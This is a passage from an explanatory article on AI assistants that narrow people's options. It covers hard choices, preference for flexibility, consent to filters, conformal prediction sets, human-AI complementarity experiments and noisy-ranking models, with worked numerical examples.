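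A system that gives every option a single score can't represent this. Of any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal, so the system always ranks one option above the other or treats them as tied. With w at 0.55, the teacher's assistant scores friends at 3.55 and work at 3.3, so it ranks friends higher even if she would be torn between them.

Some systems instead keep every option that no other option beats on all counts. This doesn't identify hard choices either, because it keeps options the person could easily rule out. In Wang's example, such a system can't choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since the cake does better on one count.

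A filter can therefore remove an option that falls just below the cutoff even though the person would have found the choice hard, and she may never learn that there was a choice to make. Wang's argument is about AI systems that make decisions themselves, and Wang doubts that it applies directly to chatbots, which generate text about options rather than calculating which is best. The argument applies more clearly to assistants that sort options by score before showing them.

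Wang also explores a possible solution in which the system contains several scoring models with slightly different weights, each representing a reasonable way to balance the objectives. If every model gives the same option the highest score, the system treats that option as preferred. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard.

Suppose the teacher considers any w between 0.5 and 0.7 reasonable. At 0.5, friends beat work 3.5 to 3. At 0.7, work beats friends 4.2 to 3.7. Television never comes first in this range, so the assistant could leave it out and show her the other two. A slightly better restaurant wouldn't settle the choice between them, as should be the case when a choice is hard. Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, but choosing a range requires less false precision than choosing one number. Wang hasn't tested whether the method is practical.

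How much this matters depends on the choice. Wang thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona for a vacation. An arbitrary pick seems wrong for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his mother. By thinking it through, the student also decides what kind of person to be. Choosing how to spend one Thursday evening is more like choosing the vacation. Giving up most evenings for a year is a weightier decision, but the teacher could make it one evening at a time without seeing it presented as an option.

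The main objection to the mixed menu is that it leaves the decision to the teacher at seven on Thursday, when television is most tempting. She would see her friends, which she scores at 4 in the long run, but Gul and Pesendorfer's formula subtracts 2 for the effort of resisting the television. The mixed menu is therefore worth only 2 to her, while a menu with only work on it would be worth 6.

She may also not want to decide at all. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, points out that people often prefer not to choose, and that making them choose overrides their wishes. The designer also still decides which desires the menu includes, and this menu doesn't include an early night.

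### When the person doesn't know what she will want

Another reason to keep several options, besides hard choices, is that the teacher may not know in the morning how she will feel in the evening. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who never prefer a menu with fewer options and sometimes prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He shows that they behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

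Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, builds on this model. In Sadowski's notation, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ π(s) × max uₛ(x).

Here s is a possible future state of the person, π(s) is its probability, and uₛ(x) is how much she would value option x in that state. The formula takes the value of the best option on the menu in each state, then averages these values, weighted by π(s).

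Suppose the teacher has a 70% chance of having energy on Thursday and a 30% chance of being exhausted. These scores describe what would be good for her in each state, so television on an exhausted evening counts as rest rather than temptation.

| Evening | If she has energy | If she is exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 6 | 0 |
| Friends | 4 | 2 |
| Television | 1 | 5 |

A menu with only work is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Adding television raises its value to 4.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7. Adding friends as well changes nothing, because seeing friends isn't the best option in either state. An assistant that keeps options open for Kreps's reason could therefore drop seeing friends, the compromise that the fixed rule with equal weights recommended.

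Kreps's model and Wang's argument support a longer menu for different reasons. In Kreps's model, the teacher will know what she wants by evening, and an assistant with good enough information could calculate the right menu. But a hard choice remains hard even after she has all the facts. The designer can ask her whether knowing how her day went would settle the choice. If it would, the assistant can wait until evening to shorten the menu. If she would still be torn, it should leave her both options.

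The people in Kreps's model never want options removed, which is unrealistic for anyone who struggles with temptation. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model so that a person can want flexibility in some situations and commitment in others. The teacher might want television on the menu in case she is exhausted, but worry that it will tempt her when she isn't.

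The designer also can't easily learn from her preferences over menus how often she expects to be exhausted. Sadowski points out that standard models of flexibility can't separate how likely a future taste is from how strong it would be. If the designer assumed a 50% chance of exhaustion instead of 30%, multiplying all the scores for energetic evenings by 1.4 and those for exhausted evenings by 0.6 would give every menu the same value as before. Sadowski's solution is to let the choice of menu depend on circumstances that others can observe. An assistant could do this by asking her which menu she would want after a late meeting and which after a free afternoon.

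### What happens when people choose their menus in advance

In Toussaert's laboratory experiment, people said in advance whether they wanted access to a tempting story during a dull task. Having no access was the first choice of 54 of the 120 participants (45%), while 41 most wanted to be free to choose whether to read it. Neither withholding the story from everyone nor offering it to everyone would have suited all of them.

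Many of these preferences were weak. Toussaert asked participants whether they would give up 1 to 50 cents, or spend 1 to 10 extra minutes on the task, to get the arrangement they ranked higher. Of the 43 who wanted the story removed but still preferred a free choice to guaranteed access, 25 would give up money or time to have it removed. The average price across all 43, with minutes converted to money, was 14 cents. A designer who offers a free checkbox for hiding television should expect some people to tick it without caring much whether television is hidden.

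People also make mistakes about their own future behavior. Toussaert asked participants to guess whether someone with the same ranking would read the story, on the theory that people judge others by themselves. Of the 87 participants who then got the free choice, about three quarters acted as they had predicted. Sixteen read the story, and nearly half of those had expected not to.

The people who ask for a shorter menu may also not be those who need it most. Among the 43, those who were more confident that they would resist the story tended to pay more to remove it, once Toussaert accounted for how interesting they found it, though this result was statistically weak. Toussaert also cites a field experiment in Chicago in which people who committed to food choices in advance had been less likely to switch to unhealthier food before. Some other studies find a weak relationship in the opposite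 direction. If the Chicago pattern is common, a purely voluntary filter will mostly help people who were already coping.

The experiment still supports asking the person, because participants' rankings helped predict what they would do, and the assistant would otherwise have to guess. But the experiment took place within two hours in a quiet laboratory. The teacher's answer on Sunday must still hold on Thursday, and more can change in that time.

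### Getting consent and letting people revise it

The designer could show the teacher the four menus for a typical Thursday and ask which she would like to receive. That is easier to answer than how much weight her long-run ranking deserves. Sunstein similarly suggests asking people what kind of choice engine they want, such as a simple one with few options or a detailed one. As an alternative, he mentions starting each person with the kind that the AI predicts she would choose if she were informed and unbiased. That brings back the problem of who decides what counts as a bias, so asking is better where it's practical.

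If the designer asks the teacher only on Sunday, her answer will favor the desires she has that day, so the assistant should ask her again on a Thursday evening. If the two answers agree, the assistant has good reason to follow them. If they disagree, the mixed menu is a sensible fallback because it keeps options that serve both sets of desires. The teacher could also decline to answer and let the assistant decide, as long as she can change her mind.

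Her consent should cover a specific filter. Agreeing to hide television on weeknights during exam season doesn't mean agreeing to hide her friends' invitations, even if hiding those would also help her grade more essays. The filter should also have an end date, after which the assistant goes back to the mixed menu unless she renews the filter. Otherwise, a resolution she made for three busy weeks could shape her evenings for years.

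Revising the policy raises the same conflict. If she can cancel the filter instantly, she may do so whenever she is tired, but if canceling is difficult, she may be stuck with a bad policy. One compromise is to let her tighten the filter immediately but loosen it only from the next morning. She would also need a way to make an exception for a single evening, since her friend might be in town only that night. If she makes many exceptions, the assistant should ask her the next day whether she was glad of them, because it can't tell from their number alone whether she is giving in to temptation or the policy is bad.

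Even regular renewal isn't enough if the filter has gradually changed what she wants, a concern raised in the Cosmos Institute essay. The assistant could save her original reasons in her own words and show them to her each month next to a list of what it left out. The list might show that she missed six dinners with people she had meant to see, which a record of her picks would not reveal.

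## Deciding how many options to leave open

When some answers to a task are measurably better than others, a designer can offer people different numbers of options and count how often they end up with the right answer. For example, a birdwatcher who photographs a small brown bird wants to know its species, and a specialist can later tell her if she got it right. This test wouldn't work for the teacher, because nobody can check whether she spent her Thursday evening correctly.

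Suppose a birdwatching app covers 16 species. People who choose from all 16 name 76% of the birds correctly. The app also has a classifier, a program that estimates from the photo how likely each species is, and its top guess is right 85% of the time. If the app uses a hard filter, people can be right only when the correct species is on the menu, so

accuracy = (share of menus that include the right answer) × (share of those menus from which people pick it).

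With invented figures for the menus in between, the results might look like this.

| Menu | Right answer included | Picked when included | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top guess only | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Short | 90% | 97% | 87% |
| Medium | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| Long | 99% | 84% | 83% |
| All 16 species | 100% | 76% | 76% |

Longer menus include the right answer more often, but they also include more species that people confuse with it. The short and medium menus achieve *complementarity*, meaning the person and the assistant together have a lower error than either has alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this as a yes-or-no property, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points. A designer should therefore also look at the size of the gain.

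A person and a classifier can be more accurate together than either is alone if they make different mistakes. For example, the classifier might rule out 14 of 16 species from the plumage, and the birdwatcher might know that one of the remaining two never visits her area in winter. But if she is unsure about the same birds as the classifier, the remaining species are the ones she finds hardest to tell apart.

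### How conformal prediction builds a menu

A designer who wants 90% of menus to include the right answer can use *conformal prediction*. This method turns a classifier's probabilities into a *prediction set*, a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and an option-filtering assistant shows that list as its menu. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

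The designer starts with photos that the classifier didn't see in training and whose species are known. She scores each photo as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the true species, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With n photos and an accepted miss rate of α, she sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as her threshold.

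With 19 photos and a miss rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 18th score. If that score is 0.85, the menu for a new photo lists every species with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives one species a probability of 0.97 for a sharp photo, the menu has one species. If it gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and several small ones for a blurred photo, the menu has three.

The method works because the new photo's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions among the old and new scores. In 18 of those 20 positions, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right species is on the menu. This is true however good the classifier is, though a poor one produces longer menus. The argument assumes that the new photos come from the same source as the old ones, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds if the birdwatcher moves to another continent.

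Luck also matters when there are few photos. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how much the share of menus with the right answer varies from one batch of photos to another. With 19 photos, that share typically falls between about 83% and 97%. With 1,200, the number used in many of the paper's simulations, it is usually within one percentage point of 90%.

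The guarantee is an average over many cases. In an example from *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), the method narrows a patient's possible diseases to B and D with 95% confidence. That figure describes how often such lists include the correct disease across all patients, and the list may be much less reliable for a patient with unusual symptoms. Similarly, if a species makes up 2% of all photos, the method could omit it from every list where it belongs and still include the correct species 95% of the time overall.

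*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) addresses this problem with two large collections of plant and wildlife photos. Adjusting the scores for each species' frequency made simulated decision-makers more accurate on the species they did worst on, and only slightly less accurate on those they did best on. A designer who cares about rare answers should therefore check accuracy separately for each kind of answer.

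### Making people pick from the menu

Earlier decision aids usually showed people one answer and let them decide when to trust it, which people find hard. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues proposed giving people a prediction set, a list of possible answers chosen by a classifier, and requiring them to choose from it. People then don't have to judge whether to trust the classifier, and the designer can control how often the set leaves out the correct answer.

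They tested the idea on simulated people who, when an option is removed, choose among the rest in the same proportions as before. Suppose people who see a wren call it a wren 60% of the time, a dunnock 30% and a sparrow 10%. Leaving the sparrow off the menu raises their accuracy to 60/90 = 67%, while leaving the dunnock off raises it to 60/70 = 86%. As with Alice's three routes, removing the option that people most often mistake for the right one helps most.

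In tasks with ten possible answers, the simulated people achieved the following accuracy.

| Person alone | Classifier alone | Person choosing from the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 70% | 70% | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 30% | 90% | 91% |

The gain is largest when the person and the classifier are about equally good. A poor classifier hardly helps a skilled person, but it does no harm, because the method for choosing α then makes the menus longer. In general, more skilled people did best with longer menus.

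These gains are probably overestimated. The simulated people's mistakes depend on the right answer but not on how hard the photo is. Real people and classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same photos, so they can correct fewer of each other's mistakes.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested 2,751 people instead of running simulations. The participants made about 194,000 choices, sorting distorted photos into 16 categories such as dog, truck and chair. On their own, they were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Some participants had to choose from the menu, while others could also use an "Other" button to give an answer that wasn't listed.

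People who had to choose from the menu were more accurate at every competitive menu length than people with the button, even though the button lets people recover when the right answer is missing. Those with the button made such recoveries less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed. This comparison doesn't fully explain the difference in accuracy, because people without the button can also pick the wrong answer from the menu. The accuracy results are stronger evidence, though they come from one set of photos and from people with no special training.

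The experiment also suggests a way to find the best menu length with far fewer trials. When the photos weren't too easy, people were more likely to find the right answer on a shorter menu that included it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore assume that someone who picks correctly from four options would also have picked correctly from any two of them that included the right answer, and that someone who fails with four would also have failed with six. Each answer then gives information about many menu lengths. The assumption can't be exactly true of everyone, but when they scrambled the data to break it for every photo, one of their search methods still chose a length that was only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

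### What happened when people were free to ignore the menu

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested soft filters in a randomized trial with 600 participants. Participants identified objects in photos shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in Reddit comments, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. Some got no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a prediction set. The top-three lists and the prediction sets included the right answer about equally often, and participants could choose any answer, listed or not.

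People did better with prediction sets than with the fixed list of three answers in all three tasks. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with the fixed list. The prediction sets were shorter on average (between 1.7 and 2.5 answers), and their length also showed people how unsure the model was. They helped most when they contained only one answer. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the emotion task's sets from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

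The sets achieved complementarity, meaning that people using them beat both the model and people without help, in only one of the three tasks, the photo task. In the other two, the model alone did better than people with any kind of menu. In the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, about eight points more often than people with prediction sets. When the model was especially bad at recognizing an object, such as a bandage or a bucket, its menus tended to make people worse at recognizing it too.

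Other results are also mixed. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that on easy images, prediction sets were no better than showing one top answer or a fixed number of answers, and sometimes worse. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the value of prediction sets for human decisions "remains elusive", because people can have a guarantee of how often the sets contain the right answer and still not know how to use them.

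Other ways of combining people and AI have run into similar trouble. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports on 3,957 items from six safety-related areas. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of them. On another 12.7%, the AI was wrong but a group of people working without help was right, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. None of the methods tested achieved this gain consistently. People who saw AI assistance corrected fewer of its mistakes, and sending some items to people and others to the AI didn't reliably help. The result shows that people and an AI can make different mistakes without doing better together, but it isn't direct evidence against hard filters, because these methods didn't restrict people to a menu.

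*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models when a person and an AI can do better together than either would alone (complementarity). In the model, people misuse AI advice to some extent, so a weak AI can do more harm than good, and a very strong one does better on its own. Complementarity is possible only between these extremes, and the range shrinks as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's. The theory is about advice rather than menus, but it gives designers a reason to repeat their measurements whenever the AI improves, because people choosing from a menu may no longer do better than the AI alone.

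### Choosing actions instead of answers

A photo has one right label, but many tasks require a series of actions, each of which can be better or worse. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the hard filter to such tasks. An AI scores every action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The menu includes every action whose score is within a chosen distance ε (epsilon) of the best.

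Suppose five actions have rescaled scores of 1, 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.

| ε | Lowest score allowed | Actions on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

When ε is 0, the AI in effect decides, and when it is 1, the person chooses freely. In between, the number of options depends on the situation. With ε at 0.1, for example, the person gets one option when the AI scores one action clearly above the rest, and several when the best actions have similar scores.

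Designers should check for a side effect of the rescaling, which is that adding one terrible option can lengthen the menu. Suppose the five scores above were −10, −10.5, −12, −16 and −20 before rescaling. If a sixth action with a score of −110 becomes available, the first five scores rescale to 1, 0.995, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.90. All five are now within 0.1 of the best, so the menu grows from two actions to five.

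The full rule also adds a small random boost to the score of every action except the best. Without the boost, the action that scores 0.95 would be off the menu until ε reached 0.05 and always on it after that. With a boost of the size used in the experiment, its chance of being on the menu is about 5% when ε is 0.03, 32% at 0.04 and 100% at 0.05. People's average results then change gradually with ε, which makes the best value of ε easier to find.

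The search starts by splitting the range of ε from 0 to 1 in half and having people play several games at the middle of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. Because results change gradually with ε, the average at 0.25 is also evidence about nearby values. The algorithm drops any part of the range whose average is so far below the best one that it is unlikely to contain the best ε. It then cuts the remaining parts in half and tests the middle of each with more games than before. When it has used up its budget of games, it returns the value with the best average.

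The designer has to tell the algorithm how quickly results can change with ε. If her estimate is too low, the algorithm may discard the part of the range that contains the best value, and if it is too high, the algorithm wastes games on bad values.

### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the rule with 1,600 people, who each played ten games. The game shows a forest as a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire may spread to neighboring tiles. The player tries to save as many tiles as possible. The system grays out some of the burning tiles, and the player must choose from the rest. The AI that scored the tiles had learned by playing 150,000 simulated games, and it played much better than people did on their own.

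With the best ε, about 0.1, people did 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score counts the tiles that caught fire, with later losses counting slightly less. The 2.31% gain is the relevant one for a designer who could let the AI play by itself. It was statistically significant, and several values of ε beat the AI. But the researchers appear to have picked the best ε and measured its advantage on the same games, which tends to overstate the advantage slightly.

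They also tested the search algorithm on results from these games, rather than using it to choose menus for new players. It came closer to the best ε than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over the whole range of ε. One successful search had a limit of 30,000 games, which is feasible for a popular app but not for a small clinic.

The experiment is the clearest evidence that a hard filter can improve a series of decisions, but it covers only one toy task, with a score everyone agrees on. A delivery app has no such score for dinner, and its customers have different tastes. The system also used the same ε throughout each game, although people might need more freedom at some moments than at others. The researchers don't yet know what determines how much people add to the AI's choices, so it is hard to predict which other tasks would benefit.

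### How restriction feels

Menu length affects more than accuracy. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second videos, each ending in an emergency such as strong wind or a failing battery. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always listed six actions, but participants could select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. The rest were grayed out, as if an AI had advised against them.

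People with one selectable action decided faster and more accurately than any other group. This was bound to happen, because the correct action was always selectable in the first nine rounds, so people with one option only had to click on it. The design therefore favors restriction, and the result doesn't show how an imperfect AI would perform. If the AI had grayed out the correct action 15% of the time, nobody in the one-option group could have scored above 85%.

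Overall, accuracy didn't differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. In the first round, people with six options were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but by the ninth round they had almost caught up. Offering fewer options may therefore help beginners most.

People with one option felt less autonomous than everyone else. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. These gaps grew with experience. On a seven-point scale, people with one option rated their autonomy about half a point lower than people with six did after the first round, and 0.9 points lower after the ninth. For meaningfulness, the difference grew from 0.3 to 0.7 points. Motivation didn't differ between the groups, though they used the system for only about ten minutes.

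Among people with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous decided more accurately, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that autonomy may improve performance, but people who are doing well may also feel more in control.

Going from one option to two made the biggest difference to how people felt, and adding more had little further effect. This is convenient for designers, but Faas and colleagues warn that it also invites abuse, since a second option that makes no practical difference might make people feel in charge.

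The drone results also raise a question about prediction sets, which help most when they contain a single answer. A birdwatcher whose menus often contain one species will spend much of her time approving the classifier's guesses. Faas and colleagues tested only menus that stayed the same length, so it isn't clear whether occasionally choosing between several species would keep her work meaningful.

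### A procedure for choosing the length

For a task with answers that someone can check, these results suggest the following steps.

1. Measure how often people are right on their own, how often the AI is right on its own, and how often each is right when the other is wrong. If people rarely catch the AI's mistakes, no menu will add much accuracy.
2. Let the length vary with the AI's uncertainty. Use a prediction set if there is one right answer, and the ε rule if several actions can be good to different degrees.
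3. Try several settings on real users, assigning them at random. Include the AI's top choice alone and the full set, so that the comparison shows whether any menu beats both.
4. Choose the setting with the best results, then measure it again on new cases. If two settings are about equally accurate, prefer the one that more often leaves people a real choice.
5. Check the results separately for rare answers, for beginners and experts, and for mistakes that would be especially costly. Lengthen the menu where the average hides a serious problem.
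6. Repeat the measurements when the AI, the users or the cases change.

If nobody can agree on a score, the designer has nothing to measure in the third step and has to go back to asking people which of their desires the filter should serve.

### When the AI removes the best option

Even a well-chosen menu will sometimes leave out the right answer. The medium menu in the birdwatching app does so for 5% of photos, and with a hard filter the birdwatcher is then certain to be wrong. In a task with several steps, the person may get another chance. A burning tile that the wildfire system grays out may be selectable on the next turn, though the fire may have spread by then.

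The designer could add a button that opens the full list of species. If people use it to find the right answer in 40% of the 5% of cases where the menu left it out, their accuracy rises by 5% × 40% = 2 percentage points. But if they also use it to replace a correct pick with a wrong one in 3% of the other cases, they lose 95% × 3% = 2.85 points, so the button makes them slightly less accurate overall. If the menu included the right answer only 80% of the time, people with the same habits would gain 8 points and lose 2.4, so the button would be well worth having.

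The override button is also worth having when a missed answer could do great harm, even if it lowers average accuracy a little. A doctor who recognizes a rare, dangerous disease must be able to name it whether or not it is on the menu. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, who favor hard filters, accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. If the prediction set is empty, the assistant should show every option.

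People can't choose an option that a hard filter has removed, so their picks will never show that the right answer was missing. The designer can find out how often this happens by showing the full set for a small random share of cases and having a specialist check the answers. If the filter would have removed the right species from 12% of these photos instead of the expected 5%, she should show everyone the full list until she has recalibrated the filter with recent photos.

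## Filtering for people whose preferences differ from the assistant's ranking

The best route depends on what the driver wants, so a specialist can't check it the way they could check the name of a bird. One driver wants to arrive early and another wants to avoid the highway. If an app ranks routes the same way for both, its ranking will differ from at least one driver's own.

Even an assistant built for one person can rank options differently from her, because people find it hard to explain what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent how to make risky choices for someone: writing it a prompt and letting it learn from the person's past choices. About half of the participants communicated their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better with prompts, and the rest did equally well with both. Whichever method a designer uses,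 the assistant will learn some people's preferences less accurately than it would have with the other.

Song and colleagues study how much a filter can help when its ranking differs from the person's. In their model, the assistant ranks all the options and shows its top k. This is a hard filter, because the person can choose only from that menu. She has a true ranking but perceives it with some error, and she picks whichever option on the menu looks best to her at the time. The assistant's ranking can also contain random errors. They call an assistant *misaligned* if its ranking would differ from hers even without these errors. The misaligned assistant in this model still ranks honestly, unlike one that filters for its maker's profit.

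### Alice's routes

In the route example, Alice mistakes the second-best route for the best 10% of the time. If her true ranking is x1, x2, x3 and only x1 has any value to her, her results depend on which routes are on the menu.

| Menu | Usual pick | Pick when she makes the mistake | How often she gets x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2 | 90% |
| x1, x2 | x1 | x2 | 90% |
| x1, x3 | x1 | x1 | 100% |
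| x2, x3 | x2 | x2 | 0% |

An app with the same ranking as Alice would show her x1 and x2, and she would do no better than on her own. She needs an app that also ranks x1 first but ranks x3 second.

If the app knew that x1 was Alice's favorite, it could just show her that route, so the example is more useful with a second user. Suppose Bob's true ranking is x3, x2, x1, but like Alice, he puts x2 first one time in ten. A menu of x1 and x3 gives both of them their favorite every time. A menu of x1 and x2 gives Alice her favorite 90% of the time and never gives Bob his.

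### The Mallows model of noisy rankings

Alice makes only one kind of mistake. A model that Colin Mallows published in 1957 allows every possible mistake but makes larger ones rarer. It measures a mistake by its *inversions*, the pairs of options that are in the wrong order. The probability of reading a ranking with d inversions is

P = exp(−φd) / Z,

where φ is the person's accuracy and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra inversion multiplies the probability by exp(−φ). If φ is about 0.69, this factor is one half, and someone whose true ranking is x1, x2, x3 reads it as follows.

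| Ranking she reads | Inversions | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 8 | 38.1% |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 4 | 19.0% |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 4 | 19.0% |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 2 | 9.5% |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 2 | 9.5% |
| x3, x2, x1 | 3 | 1 | 4.8% |

The weights add up to 21. The chance that she picks x1 from a menu is the total weight of the rankings that place x1 above everything else on that menu, divided by 21. She picks x1 12/21 = 57% of the time from all three options, 14/21 = 67% from x1 and x2, and 16/21 = 76% from x1 and x3. As in Alice's case, she picks her favorite most often when it is paired with the option she likes least.

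### When a different ranking helps

Now suppose that the assistant's ranking is noisy too, with the same accuracy, so the menu varies. If its own ranking is x1, x3, x2, it shows x1 and x3 with probability 12/21, x1 and x2 with probability 6/21, and x2 and x3 otherwise. The person then gets x1 with probability

12/21 × 16/21 + 6/21 × 14/21 = 63%.

The same calculation for every ranking the assistant could have gives these results.

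| Assistant's ranking | How often the person gets x1 |
|---|---|
| x1, x3, x2 | 62.6% |
| x1, x2, x3 (same as hers) | 59.9% |
| No assistant | 57.1% |
| x3, x1, x2 | 53.1% |
| x2, x1, x3 | 49.0% |
| x3, x2, x1 | 31.3% |
| x2, x3, x1 | 29.9% |

Song and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They compare two assistants whose rankings differ only in the order of two options. The person does better with the assistant that disagrees with her about those options if both are among the ones she values least, but worse if one is her favorite and the other is worth less to her. When only her favorite has any value, the best assistant therefore ranks it first and everything else in the reverse of her order, while the worst ranks it last and keeps the rest in her order. The proofs cover the Mallows model and any other model in which the options' names don't matter and putting two options in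 the wrong order makes a ranking less likely.

The result is less clear when the second-best option is also worth something. If the assistant shows the best option alongside a poor one, the person is less likely to pick the worse option by mistake, but loses more value if they do. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 5 to a driver, and the assistant can show her only two. In the *Plackett–Luce model*, another standard model of noisy choice, she picks the worse of two routes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(gap/β)), where the gap is the difference in value and a higher β means more noise.

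| Driver | Menu worth 10 and 9 | Menu worth 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 4) | Wrong 44% of the time, average value 9.56 | Wrong 22% of the time, average value 8.89 |
| Accurate (β = 0.5) | Wrong 12% of the time, average value 9.88 | Almost never wrong, average value 10.00 |

The noisy driver should get the two good routes, since she will often pick the wrong one whatever the app shows. The accurate driver does slightly better with the poor companion. For menus of two, Song and colleagues prove that disagreement about a pair of options is always harmful if the person's favorite is worth at most 1.27β more than the worse of the pair. The noisy driver just meets this condition, since her gap is 5 and the limit is 1.27 × 4 = 5.08. They also prove that disagreement helps when some other option is worth far more than the pair, the person is fairly accurate, and the two options differ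 enough in value for her to tell them apart.

Their simulations with four options suggest that disagreement between a person and the assistant about the lower-ranked options can help even when those options have some value. In a ten-option simulation, an assistant that ranked a person's bottom five in reverse order did better or worse than one that shared her whole ranking, depending on how accurate she and the assistant were.

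Song and colleagues conclude that personalizing an assistant may sometimes be harmful, which goes a little further than the theorems support. The assistant that helps most still has to agree with the person about her favorite, and it usually has to learn her tastes to do so. The results better support not filling the rest of the menu with close rivals to her favorite when only the favorite would satisfy her. If she would be nearly as happy with the rivals, showing them does little harm.

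### Two noisy readings of the same ranking

In the table of assistant rankings, the person gets her favorite 57.1% of the time alone and 59.9% of the time with an assistant that shares her ranking, even though the assistant makes as many mistakes as she does. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, prove that a person and an assistant together find the best option more often than either would alone if they share a true ranking, are equally accurate, and make independent errors that follow the Mallows model. The proof also requires a menu of exactly two options, but the full set can be any size.

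The proof compares cases where the person rescues the assistant from a mistake with cases where she spoils a correct answer. Suppose the assistant reads the ranking as x3, x1, x2 and the person reads it correctly as x1, x2, x3. The assistant shows x3 and x1, and she rescues it by picking x1. Swapping x1 and x3 in both readings turns this rescue into a spoiled answer. The assistant now correctly puts x1 first, but she reads the ranking backwards and picks x3.

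Every rescue pairs up with exactly one spoiled answer in this way, so there are as many rescues as spoiled answers. But with the probabilities above, this rescue is four times as likely as its spoiled counterpart, because the swap removes one inversion from the assistant's reading but adds three to the person's, and a backwards reading is rare. Donahue and colleagues show that, under their conditions, no rescue is less likely than its counterpart and some are more likely.

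The gain is less certain when one side is more accurate, and it depends heavily on which side that is. Suppose the assistant narrows three options to a menu of two. If the person is more accurate, she still gains as long as her φ is at most 0.3 higher than the assistant's and at most 1.3 times as large. If the assistant is more accurate and its φ is 1 or more, a lead of only 0.15 is enough to rule out any gain over the assistant alone.

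For example, suppose that either the person or the assistant has an accuracy φ of 0.69 and the other has 1.39. Together they find the best option 72% of the time if the more accurate one makes the final pick and 65% if it builds the menu. The more accurate one alone would find it 76% of the time, so the gap in accuracy is too large for working together to help in either case. A good assistant already puts the best option on most of its menus, so making it more accurate adds little, while a more accurate person chooses better from every menu.

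Some evidence for this comes from AI systems. In *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, Shahkar, Song and colleagues had one language model shorten the list of answers to multiple-choice questions and another choose from it. Pairs seldom beat the better model alone. When they did, the two models tended to be about equally accurate, with the better one choosing last. But Donahue and colleagues derive their limits for menus that always have two options. In the wildfire game, where the menu's length varied with the situation, people choosing from the menus did slightly better than an AI that was much stronger than they were on their own.

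### When people anchor on the assistant's order

The gain from combining two readings depends on the person forming her own opinion. If she sees the assistant's ranking first, she may *anchor* on it, meaning that she adjusts her own ranking toward it. Donahue and colleagues model this by changing how they count the errors in her reading:

errors = (1 − w) × (inversions from the true ranking) + w × (inversions from the assistant's ranking).

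The weight w runs from 0, when she ignores the assistant's ranking, to 1, when she takes it as the truth. With three options, a menu of two and the same accuracy as before, anchoring has the following effect.

| Weight on the assistant's order (w) | How often she gets x1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% |
| 0.25 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 47.6% |

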